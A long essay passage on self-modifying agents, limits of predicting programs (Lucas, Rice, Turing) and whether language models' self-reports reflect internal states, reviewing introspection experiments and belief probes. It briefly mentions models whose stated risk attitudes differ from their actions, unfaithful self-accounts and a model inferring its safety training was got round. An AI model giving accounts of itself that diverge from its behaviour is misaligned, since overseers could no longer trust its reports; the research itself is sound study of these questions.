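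The system can even change the rules for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up, which has its own rules, approves. This resembles the series of systems from T₀ to T₇, in which each system needed approval from one above it. The proofs concern only what the code does, so they could show that an edit preserves the results of old programs, but not that it will make an agent better at running a hospital.

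### What the agent has to know about itself

An agent must know its present goal to judge a change by it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that agents which redesign themselves will need a precise model of their own design, especially their utility functions, and so will tend to build one. The agent must also know how an edit would affect its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows this, and named relaxing the assumption as an important next step.

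Uncertainty on this point can decide the matter. Suppose the realistic chess program, whose present play is worth 8, finds an edit that would raise this to 9 if it works but would ruin its goal, leaving play worth 1, if it doesn't. With probability q that the edit works, the program should accept only if

9q + 1(1 − q) > 8,

which means that q must be above 7/8. A program that wrongly believed the edit was harmless would make the ignorant agent's mistake, even if it reasoned perfectly from that belief.

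To trust itself, an agent needs to know how it makes decisions, but not what each decision will be. Demski and colleagues assume that their agent is certain its future actions will come from its present decision rule. In Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, agents acquire some of this knowledge by learning a model of how they calculate future value.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improving systems lack a faithful model of how they process inputs, make errors and respond to changes in themselves. It calls the ability to form such a model "introspection" and distinguishes it from having a complete description of one's own structure. The Gödel machine starts with a complete description because its axioms include its own code. But an agent could have a perfect copy of its code and weights and still be unable to tell whether the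 next edit would make it play better chess or stop trying to win.

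## Why the program alone does not explain what a learning system does

A person who reads an agent's code may be no better than the agent at predicting what the next edit will do. This can seem odd. A computer only carries out its program, so it seems natural to conclude that reading the code would explain everything the machine does.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) strongly stated this view in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. He argued that the way people build a machine and the information they feed into it determine its response, which someone with enough time could calculate, so there is "no possibility of its acting on its own". The view works well for ordinary software. If a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can usually trace the wrong figure to a particular line of code, and a second copy of the program will make the same mistake with the same data.

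### Lovelace's objection

The best-known version dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published a translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In her notes to the translation, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing pointed out in 1950 that people who repeated Lovelace's statement often added the word "only", which she had not used. He thought she had described her evidence fairly. Nothing about the Analytical Engine suggested that it could learn, although with enough memory and speed it could have imitated a machine that did.

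Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what to expect. A critic might say that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine, but the same would be true of being surprised by a book or another person. Turing thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. For example, the rules of chess determine which positions are lost, but a beginner who knows the rules can still move into one without realizing it.

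Turing compared a learning machine to the American Constitution, with fixed rules and changing rules under them, and described how such a machine might work. It keeps a list of statements, and its program makes it carry out any instruction that it classes as well established. When the teacher says, "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. If its list also contains "Everything that teacher says is true", it can derive the instruction and start the homework. A machine with the same program but without that second statement would not start it. The program need not mention homework.

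Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict some of the machine's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

### One program that computes AND or OR

A network with a single unit is enough to show that code can leave behaviour open. The unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its program is:

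output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, and otherwise output 0.

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, are 1, and t is a threshold.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Output if t = 1.5 | Output if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5 the unit computes AND, and with 0.5 it computes OR. If it controlled a lock with two keyholes, the lock would need both keys at the first threshold and either key at the second. Someone who read only the code could not tell how many keys the lock needed.

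Even when the code includes the learning method, it does not fully explain what the unit computes. Suppose the program lowers the threshold t by 1 whenever the unit wrongly outputs 0, and raises it by 1 whenever the unit wrongly outputs 1. Two copies start with t = 1.5. A trainer shows both of them the inputs 1 and 0, but tells the first copy that the right answer is 1 and the second that it is 0. Both copies output 0, so the first lowers its threshold to 0.5 and now computes OR, while the second keeps its threshold and still computes AND. Their code and starting thresholds are identical, so only the trainer's answers can explain the difference.

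Someone who holds the fixed-program view could reasonably count the threshold as part of the program, since the line between program and data depends on use. That solves the problem here, because anyone who knows the threshold can work out all four outputs. But a modern network has billions of weights, and someone could print every one of them and still not know what the network would do with a budget.

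### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can correctly report how every program will behave, even when given both its code and its weights. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it never approves a payment.

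The proof is short. Suppose that there is such a procedure, C. Choose a program A that has the property and a program B that lacks it. Then write a program D, which begins by running C on D's own text (a program can contain instructions for reproducing itself) and continues as follows:

- if C answers that D has the property, D behaves exactly like B;
- if C answers that D lacks the property, D behaves exactly like A.

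Either way, C is wrong about D. But C was supposed to be right about every program, so there can be no such procedure.

No general method can answer every question about what a program will do. Turing's 1950 paper mentions one such question, whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. *Are there new models of computation* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) mentions another, whether two programs carry out the same computation. There can therefore be no general test for whether an agent that has rewritten itself will behave as it did before.

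The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still analyse particular programs or build tools that sometimes give no answer. A system that accepts only edits that come with a proof relies on the second option, because it can reject an edit without determining what the edit would do.

A frozen network with a maximum context length also has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since just ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ prompts. Turing calculated that the Manchester computer of his day, with a memory of about 20 kilobytes in modern terms, had about 10^50,000 possible states.

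Watching a system is not always enough to predict what it will do either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried.

### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

Lucas accepted that a program explains a machine completely, and argued that people therefore cannot be machines. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal system. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula G that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore cannot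 prove G, and so G is true. Lucas concluded that a person can see that G is true although the machine can never produce it, and that no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas considered machines that extend themselves. A machine could add G, the formula it cannot prove, to its assumptions, but it would then be a different machine with a new unprovable formula. It could follow a rule for adding such formulas forever, but the rule would be part of the machine, and Gödel's method would produce a formula that this machine could not prove. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved conjectures and drops any that lead to contradictions. Lucas replied that it must choose its conjectures either at random, which would be a poor imitation of intelligence, or by a rule, in which case Gödel's result applies again.

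Lucas seems to be right that a machine that changes itself by fixed rules still produces only what some fixed program could produce, so self-modification does not exempt it from Gödel's theorem. He thought that a conscious mind, by contrast, could take account of its own performance without needing a new part. He allowed that a very complex machine might become unpredictable even in principle, but said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense.

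The weaker step is the claim that people can see that G is true. They can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and the machine can also prove that G holds if the system is consistent. Lucas answered that people may reasonably assert their own consistency because, although they make mistakes, they try to correct contradictions when they find them.

### Being a machine without knowing which

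Paul Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, rebuilt the argument to find out what it does prove. He showed that a contradiction follows if three things are all true of some machine W:

- I can prove that W is adequate for arithmetic;
- I can prove that everything W can prove, I can prove too;
- W can prove everything that follows from what I can prove.

Lucas would reject the third, but rejecting either of the others also removes the contradiction. Benacerraf might therefore be a machine with a program so complex that he "cannot ascertain what it is". Writing down a machine's unprovable formula requires knowing its program, and observing only its output may never reveal that program. Even if Benacerraf met an exact copy of himself and could read its program, he could not prove both that it was adequate for arithmetic and that he could prove everything it could. He concluded that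 if he was a machine, he could not obey Socrates' instruction to know himself.

He was cautious about this result. His proof relies on the principle that whatever he can prove is true, and in an appendix he shows that a natural formal version of this principle leads to a contradiction by itself. The contradiction comes from a sentence that amounts to "I cannot prove this sentence".

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a talk first given in 1990, Lucas replied that it is empty to call a sealed box a machine without specifying its program. He proposed asking whoever makes the claim whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel formula. If it would, it is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it would not, it must be consistent, so the person asking knows that the formula is true. But that person is relying on someone else's answer, and another machine could draw the same conclusion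 from it.

Critics including the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Lucas had confused a machine's basic operations with the statements it produces. Lucas replied that this difference in level does not matter, because software can translate exactly between a machine's basic code and a higher programming language. Turing's 1950 paper suggests that it might matter, because it distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine produces something false. A machine could perform every operation correctly and still type only "0 = 1". A neural network can likewise multiply its weights correctly and give the wrong answer to a sum, so its statements need not be the theorems of any consistent system.

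Benacerraf's argument shows that a program can determine everything a system does even though the system cannot identify that program as its own. The argument concerns what a system can prove, so it does not rule out a machine knowing ordinary things about itself, such as whether it prefers gambles.

### Whether interaction goes beyond programs

The computer scientist Peter Wegner (1997) made the more radical claim that interactive systems do things no algorithm can express. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has all its input on a tape before it starts. An airline booking system receives requests while it runs, and its earlier replies may affect what people ask next. Wegner argued that no finite tape can contain all the input in advance, because someone outside the system can always add more.

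Wegner gives the example of a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other board. This person can win half the games. Wegner thought that even a machine that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, because it can use whatever intelligence is around it.

Wegner and Dina Goldin repeated the claim in 2006. Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, replied in *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He agreed that the original Turing machine does not model interaction or machines that alter their own programs, but said it can simulate both. In the comments, Goldin pointed to a formal version of her theory and asked how critics could call it both wrong and trivial. One commenter answered that the broad philosophical claims were wrong and the technical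 results behind them were trivial.

Cockshott and Michaelson describe a practical test in which someone records every keystroke that people type into a learning computer during its working life, then feeds the recording to an identical computer. The second machine will go through the same states and give the same outputs. This convincingly answers the claim that interaction adds computing power. But the recording is complete only after the interaction ends, so it can't help anyone predict what the first machine will do.

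They also concede that outside input makes a practical difference. Suppose a computer starts with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. Without input, it can fill an enormous disk, but the disk and anything the machine outputs can never contain more than about 64 kilobytes of information, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Any further information has to come from outside. Likewise, if a learning system has a short program and a great deal of training data, most of what distinguishes it from other systems must have come from the data.

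### Causes and explanations

A defender of the fixed-program view can still reasonably reply that the program, the weights, the inputs and any random numbers the system draws together determine everything it does. Rice's theorem and Wegner's examples show limits on what people can predict and explain, not gaps in what causes the system's behavior.

That is correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the program is the explanation. The code doesn't explain why one unit opens the lock with a single key and another doesn't, since both run the same code. The threshold explains the difference, and the training examples explain the threshold. For a large network, a complete list of causes would include billions of numbers, and few people could use it to decide whether to trust the system with money.

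### Describing machines by their beliefs and goals

John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gave several reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when people have its complete listing and could simulate it to find out what it will do. People usually can't observe the program's current state directly. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or might need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. No finite number of simulations will establish a general statement, such as that the program will look for another route whenever it believes a road is closed.

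McCarthy illustrated the idea of ascribing beliefs to machines with a thermostat, partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. The thermostat can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs or about matters unrelated to temperature. Nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, but McCarthy found similar language useful when the upstairs of his house became too hot. He asked whether one thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold upstairs, or another wrongly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve had stuck.

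McCarthy also imagined robots living in Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. These robots know the exact laws of their world and its starting state, but no method lets them predict every future, because a robot could use the method to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. If they simulated their world step by step, the simulation would always lag behind the present. McCarthy argued that a successful robot would need to predict other robots by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals.

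Dennett had called this approach the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but both may be too slow. It is easier to assume the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then work out its best move. This can work without any knowledge of the program, but it fails when the computer plays badly.

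McCarthy set standards for a whole set of ascribed beliefs, since a person could otherwise ascribe beliefs to almost anything. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new observations, and make the machine's behaviour look reasonable given its goals. Simpler sets are better, so a stone gets no beliefs. The machine's assertions should be among its beliefs unless there is reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying.

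These standards make ascribing beliefs to a machine less arbitrary, but they do not show that any particular part of the machine corresponds to a belief. McCarthy did not assume that the machine stores the sentences people use to describe it. This hardly matters to someone predicting a chess move, but it matters more to someone asking a machine what it believes, because the answer is informative only if it depends on something inside the machine.

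### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model's network gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, ordinary software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. People often say that the model "only predicts the next word", which is roughly right as a description of this process. "Predicts" is a little misleading after post-training, because developers have adjusted the model to give answers they prefer, as well as to continue text as its original authors would.

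The phrase is a weak explanation for the same reason as "it only compares a sum with a threshold". It is equally true of a model that prefers gambles, a model that prefers safety, and even a network with random weights that produces gibberish, so it can't explain why they differ. It also doesn't specify what the network has to do to predict well. The text after "48 × 76 =" should be 3,648, and a model that gets such problems right whatever the numbers must do something equivalent to multiplication. To predict the next move well in a record of a chess game, a model needs some way to keep track of the pieces.

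None of this shows that a language model has beliefs, since it may be able to predict some words without them. But the phrase doesn't show that it lacks beliefs either, and only evidence about particular models can settle that. The phrase is more useful as a warning about what models say about themselves. People often write sentences such as "I was worried about that", so a model that has learned to continue such writing could produce the same sentence whether or not anything inside it resembled worry.

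## What it would take for a self-report to reflect an internal state

Researchers disagree about how a sentence such as "I was worried about that" must be connected to something inside a language model to count as a report. Some think there is normally no connection and the model is imitating people. Others think it is enough for an internal state to cause the report in the right way, while still others require that the model also have better access to the state than an observer has. Interpretationists, who hold that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, treat the report as part of the pattern.

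### Imitating people's descriptions of themselves

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and then describe how it wrote it. Gemini replied that it had brainstormed, pictured the animals on the savanna, and read the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. Gemini had no way to read the poem aloud, but people describe writing poems this way, so Comșa and Shanahan concluded that its account was most likely an imitation of human descriptions.

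Many self-reports probably don't reflect an internal state, because a language model first learns by predicting text that others wrote. To continue a letter that a soldier sent from the trenches in 1916, it has to predict what a frightened soldier would write, and checking its own activations for anything like fear would not obviously help. The "I" in the letter refers to the soldier. So even if a model could examine its own states, this training would not teach it to describe them after the word "I".

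Post-training doesn't clearly make a model's self-reports reflect its internal states either, since much of it rewards answers that people like. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that human raters may encourage or discourage claims to have feelings, whatever is going on inside the model. They concluded that the statement "I am in pain" from a model of that time was little reason to think the model was in pain. A denial would be just as uninformative, because the training text also contains statements that AI assistants are never conscious.

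This argument is stronger about what training aims at than about what it produces. Models also train on problems with answers that a computer can check, and a model that noticed its own reasoning going wrong might solve more of them. However, it might notice by rereading what it had written rather than by detecting an internal state.

Models can also gain some self-knowledge without being trained for it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, trained a small model to use randomly chosen labels as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. They never trained it to describe this habit, yet it became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" They count this as introspection, which they define as computing a fact about one's own behaviour without first acting it out in text. But the model may only have given the word it would have given if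 asked the question directly. Similarly, a person asked "What would you say if I asked you the capital of France?" can answer "Paris" by thinking about France, without examining their beliefs.

### When people give the wrong reasons

People also give plausible but wrong accounts of themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen by the quality of the fabric and denied that position had influenced them.

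In another study, words that people had learned affected their answers to later questions. Nisbett and Wilson asked the participants which words had influenced them, and asked outsiders to guess. The two groups' guesses closely matched each other but not the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants, like the outsiders, had applied everyday theories about why people do things instead of looking inward.

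So people, as well as machines, can repeat plausible explanations. But these studies concern the reasons for behaviour, and someone who is wrong about why they chose a coat can still be right that they have a headache. Perez and Long cite a survey in which consciousness scientists trusted people's reports of what they perceived more than behavioural or brain measures. Similarly, a model that gives a false account of how it wrote a poem might still report some other state correctly.

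### A cause of the right kind

Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Their definition leaves open whether the model is conscious. It also doesn't require the model to observe the state directly, which is consistent with the theory that people work out their own thoughts in much the same way they work out other people's.

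In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a Turing machine that prints "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A, as its instructions specify. Putnam asked how the machine ascertains that it is in state A. The question is odd in the same way as "How do you know that you are in pain?", because the machine gathers no evidence and being in the state is enough to make it print. If it printed that one of its vacuum tubes had failed, it would make sense to ask how it had found out. *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014) describes this as an account of how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental, but objects that the idea of a functional state needs something more before it can clarify the idea of a mental state.

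Putnam's machine reports its state because a programmer connected the report to the state. Nobody programs such a connection into a language model, so researchers need a way to tell whether one exists. Tracking requires accuracy and grounding. Lindsey adds two more conditions, and each of the four excludes a different kind of case.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
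| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description from inside, and not through text the model has already produced | A model rereads its own strange replies and infers that a user has got round its safety training |
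| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before or while it describes it | A model with an artificial urge to say "love" begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" |

The last example is the hardest to exclude. The sentence may be true, and the state it describes caused it, but the model need not have represented that it was thinking about love. It started a natural answer and then produced the word that the urge made more likely. Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts, because "love" does not answer that question. Answering "yes" would seem to require some recognition of the urge. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is only indirect. A sceptic could reply that "yes" is also a convenient first step towards talking about love.

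Someone who thinks causation is enough may find internality too strict, because people often work out what they feel by talking it through, and a model can do only limited computation before producing its next word. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that the private chain of reasoning a model writes before its answer could serve as an inner monologue.

A definition can also be too generous. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, imagines a heating system in which thermostats monitor every room, adjust the heat and send the readings to the owner's phone. The system accurately reports its own states, and those states cause the reports, but few people would call this introspection. Zakharova objects that such broad accounts describe self-monitoring, which is common in complex systems, without explaining what makes some of it introspective.

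### Training a model to look inward

Perez and Long hope that training can make a model's self-reports more likely to be caused by the internal states they describe. They would train the model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, such as whether it can do a certain task or which part of a text most influenced its answer. They would leave some categories of question out of the training to test whether the model can answer those accurately too. If it could, they would ask about things nobody can check directly, such as whether it has desires.

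The model could cheat by learning facts about itself from documents, so Perez and Long would remove as many of these as possible. They would also train a comparison model on similar questions that require no self-examination. For example, one model would practise estimating its own accuracy in school mathematics, while the comparison model would practise estimating the average accuracy. Researchers would then calculate

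ratio = P(first model reports a desire) / P(comparison model reports a desire).

If the first model reported a desire 60% of the time and the comparison model 20% of the time, the ratio would be 3. Perez and Long would take a ratio above 1 as a sign that evidence from inside the model favoured the claim.

Training a model to answer questions about itself doesn't seem to be enough, because the practice might just make it readier to talk as if it had an inner life. Perez and Long therefore also want researchers to look for the internal causes of self-reports. A report of pain, for instance, would be more convincing if it depended partly on something like the model's prediction of future reward. Comșa and Shanahan worry that without such a cause, training could produce evidence of a "mysterious" ability that nobody could trace to any particular state.

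### Judging one's own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan wanted a test that a model could not pass by copying people, so they chose a setting that people do not have. A language model's network gives each possible next word a score z, and ordinary software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher sampling temperature, T, makes unusual words more common. Suppose there are only two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. The more likely word has a probability of almost 99% at T = 0.5 and 75% at T = 2. Temperature is an odd example of an internal state, because it is a setting in the software that picks the words and affects the network only through the words already picked.

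When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH".

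They counted these answers as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style and the model reasoned from that style to a correct report. They offered the answers as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test on four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They asked for factual, crazy or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). They made each of the nine requests three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 attempts per model. Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after writing a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for sentences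 about imaginary creatures.

In a second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences from the lowest and highest temperatures. Models judged the temperature used for a sentence they had just written, a sentence they were given from the same model, or a sentence from a different model. Their accuracy was no better than guessing, and they did no better on themselves than on other models.

These results count against the temperature reports even by Comșa and Shanahan's standard, which requires accuracy. They are weaker evidence about access in general, since two groups that are both guessing will score about the same, regardless of what access either might have to other states. But the disagreement would remain even if the models had scored 100%. Comșa and Shanahan would have counted the reports as a clear case of introspection, while Song and colleagues would have said that anyone who read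 the sentence could have done the same.

They compare it to taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he has not introspected. Zakharova makes a related point about whose state is being reported. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that a person who feels hunger in the usual way cannot sensibly think, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" But when a model infers a high sampling temperature from a wild sentence about elephants, it is sensible to ask whether the temperature was its own, because the sentence would look the same if another model had written it.

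### Better access than an observer has

Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as the outsider would make more. This matters in practice because if an outside model can judge a model's temperature setting just as well, asking the model itself adds nothing to what people could learn from a separate check.

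MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* similarly compares a model's description of itself with a description of it by a second model that has equal resources and can see all the inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter test. The model must be able to use the state because its activations or sampling process encode that state, and an observer who sees only the text must be unable to recover it reliably.

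Aoki and colleagues built a test of control on this principle. Models had to repeat one fixed sentence fifty times while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations, such as how positive a classifier judged those activations to be. A reader of the conversation could not tell what the score measured. The four models did slightly better than a comparison condition, but not consistently. The test was of whether models could change a state, though, and a system might be able to report a state it cannot change.

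Song and colleagues' definition of introspection compares a model with observers, so a model could stop being introspective without changing if someone invented an efficient and accurate tool for reading its activations. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to ask the model or an observer, but it is a strange way to define an ability that is supposed to belong to the model.

Leaving out cost causes a different problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, write the requirement for privileged access as

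I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high,

where t is the text the model receives, h(t) is the resulting activations, y is the fact it has to report, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, this is impossible when y depends only on the activations of an ordinary frozen model. The text determines the activations, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could work out y from the text. The requirement makes sense only for an observer with limited means, or when researchers change the activations directly, as in concept injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Lindsey's experiments of that kind with demonstrating privileged access.

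Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model relies on its activations when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a second-order process, which takes a representation of the model's own computation as its input. This process should be able to fail separately from that computation. For example, a model might get a sum right but misjudge how likely it was to be right. They argue that behaviour alone cannot show that a model has such a process, so researchers also have to study the mechanism.

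The definitions therefore disagree about some fairly simple cases:

| Case | Caused in the right way? | Better access than an observer? | Meets all four of Lindsey's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model correctly judges its temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No | No |
| A model with an urge to say "love" says it is thinking about love | Probably | Probably | No |
| Putnam's machine prints "I am in state A" | Yes | Yes, if its state is hard to see | No |

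It may be fair for scientists studying introspection to require that a self-report come from a second-order process, one that monitors the agent's other processes, but someone managing a budget does not need this. If an agent's statement that it likes gambles reliably depends on the disposition that makes it gamble, the statement is useful whether or not a separate monitoring process produced it. The requirement may also be too strict for people, since some philosophers think that people also know their own minds by inference.

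### Reports as part of the belief

Interpretationists would object that these definitions require an internal state that matches the report. On their view, if a man says he trusts his brother, lends him money and gives him a key to his house, he trusts him. Nobody has to find a brain state that matches the word "trust". His statement, the loan and the key are all part of the behaviour that makes the description correct.

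On this view, people are usually right about their own beliefs partly because their sincere statements help determine what they believe. Similarly, McCarthy's standards for ascribing beliefs to machines normally count a machine's assertions among its beliefs. Perez and Long quote Dennett's prediction that a robot able to hold robust conversations would "rival its own monitors" as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling.

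A report can also help make itself true. When a model writes "I will check the figures twice", the sentence enters its context and may make a second check more likely. It would be odd to call the statement false just because the model had no such intention before writing it.

Interpretationism works best when a model's words and actions agree. Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report one attitude to risk while acting on another, and an interpretationist would have to say either that the model had no settled attitude or that its bets counted for more than its answers. The view is also less useful for passing states. A model might have the activation pattern for aquariums while copying a sentence about something else, and its behaviour might show no sign of this. If anything made the statement "I was thinking about aquariums" true in that case, it would be the activations.

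The more a statement helps to constitute a preference, the less it is independent evidence of that preference. So a bank that wants to know whether an agent is cautious still has to watch what the agent does with money.

### The network or the character

Anyone who holds one of these four positions also has to decide whose states a report is about. Shanahan has described a chatbot as a network playing the part of a helpful assistant. Zakharova compares a chatbot's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist. The real writer may have examined some feelings while writing the diary, but a reader cannot learn this from it.

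Zakharova argues that in a model's case there is nobody who could introspect. Each step of a conversation is a separate run of the network, possibly in a different data centre, and the transcript is the main connection between steps. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person persists through the right kind of connections between earlier and later mental states, such as memories and lasting intentions. Zakharova does not think a transcript is enough, because any model could take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. Comșa and Shanahan noticed this difficulty and reduced it by having Gemini write its sentence and judge it within a single response.

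The argument is persuasive for reports about the past. If someone gives a conversation to a new model and asks why it made an earlier remark, the model cannot remember a reason it never had. The argument is less persuasive for reports about the present, since a person with severe memory loss can still report a headache. Zakharova allows that someone might accept a subject that exists only for a moment, and then relies on the argument about mistaking another's state for one's own. That argument works well against reports that a model bases on public text, but not obviously against reports that depend directly on its activations.

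A character's statements can also reveal something about the network. A model writing dialogue for Scrooge will have him refuse to give to charity and, if another character asks why, complain about the cost of helping the poor. Both lines draw on the same stored description of a miser, and the network can write them without examining itself. Similarly, an assistant that likes gambles may draw on one stored description both when it bets and when it answers questions about its attitude to risk.

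The assistant's answer "I like risks" would probably count as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate process. An accurate answer about risk would not make the character's other statements reliable. The same assistant might say it had read a poem aloud, because that also fits the character.

### What experiments could settle

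Some of this disagreement is about which cases deserve the word "introspection", and no experiment can decide that. But the positions also depend on facts about particular models:

- **Does a report change when only the internal state changes?** If the text stays the same and the report still changes to match the state, imitation of human writing is not a full explanation.
- **Does a model describe itself better than an equally equipped observer does?** Song and colleagues' definition depends on this, and the comparison has to use a task on which somebody does better than chance.
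- **Can reporting fail separately from the task?** If damage to one part of a network spoiled its judgement of its answers but not the answers themselves, that would support a second-order process.
- **Does the report survive a change of character?** If the same network in the same state gives one account as a cheerful assistant and another as a gloomy one, at least one of them is describing the part it plays.
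- **Do a model's statements fit its choices across many situations?** An interpretationist needs a fairly stable pattern before ascribing a belief or preference, and anyone who relies on the statements needs one too.

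## Whether there are beliefs and intentions inside to report

A model that says "I believe that Paris is in France" can be reporting a belief only if it has something that functions as one. Otherwise, it may produce the sentence just because those words often occur together. The same applies to intentions: "I will check the figures twice" might describe a plan that is already guiding the model, or it might only be a natural thing to write.

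### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the network, in the form of an internal mark that separates the sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false and that helps determine what it writes. They accept that many accounts of belief, such as interpretationism, don't require such a mark.

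Herrmann and Levinstein have practical reasons for looking inside the model. Researchers can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. However, researchers can read and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from behaviour alone. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because models now work as agents on long tasks.

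They set four conditions, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers usually look for a candidate with a probe, a small separate model that receives the network's activations but not the text. The simplest kind computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from sentences labelled true or false. A positive score means "true".

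Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe reads from a model are mostly true on subjects the model should know about, since beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. Early probes by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. A probe that had only learned whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would label both the sentence and its negation true, and be right half the time.

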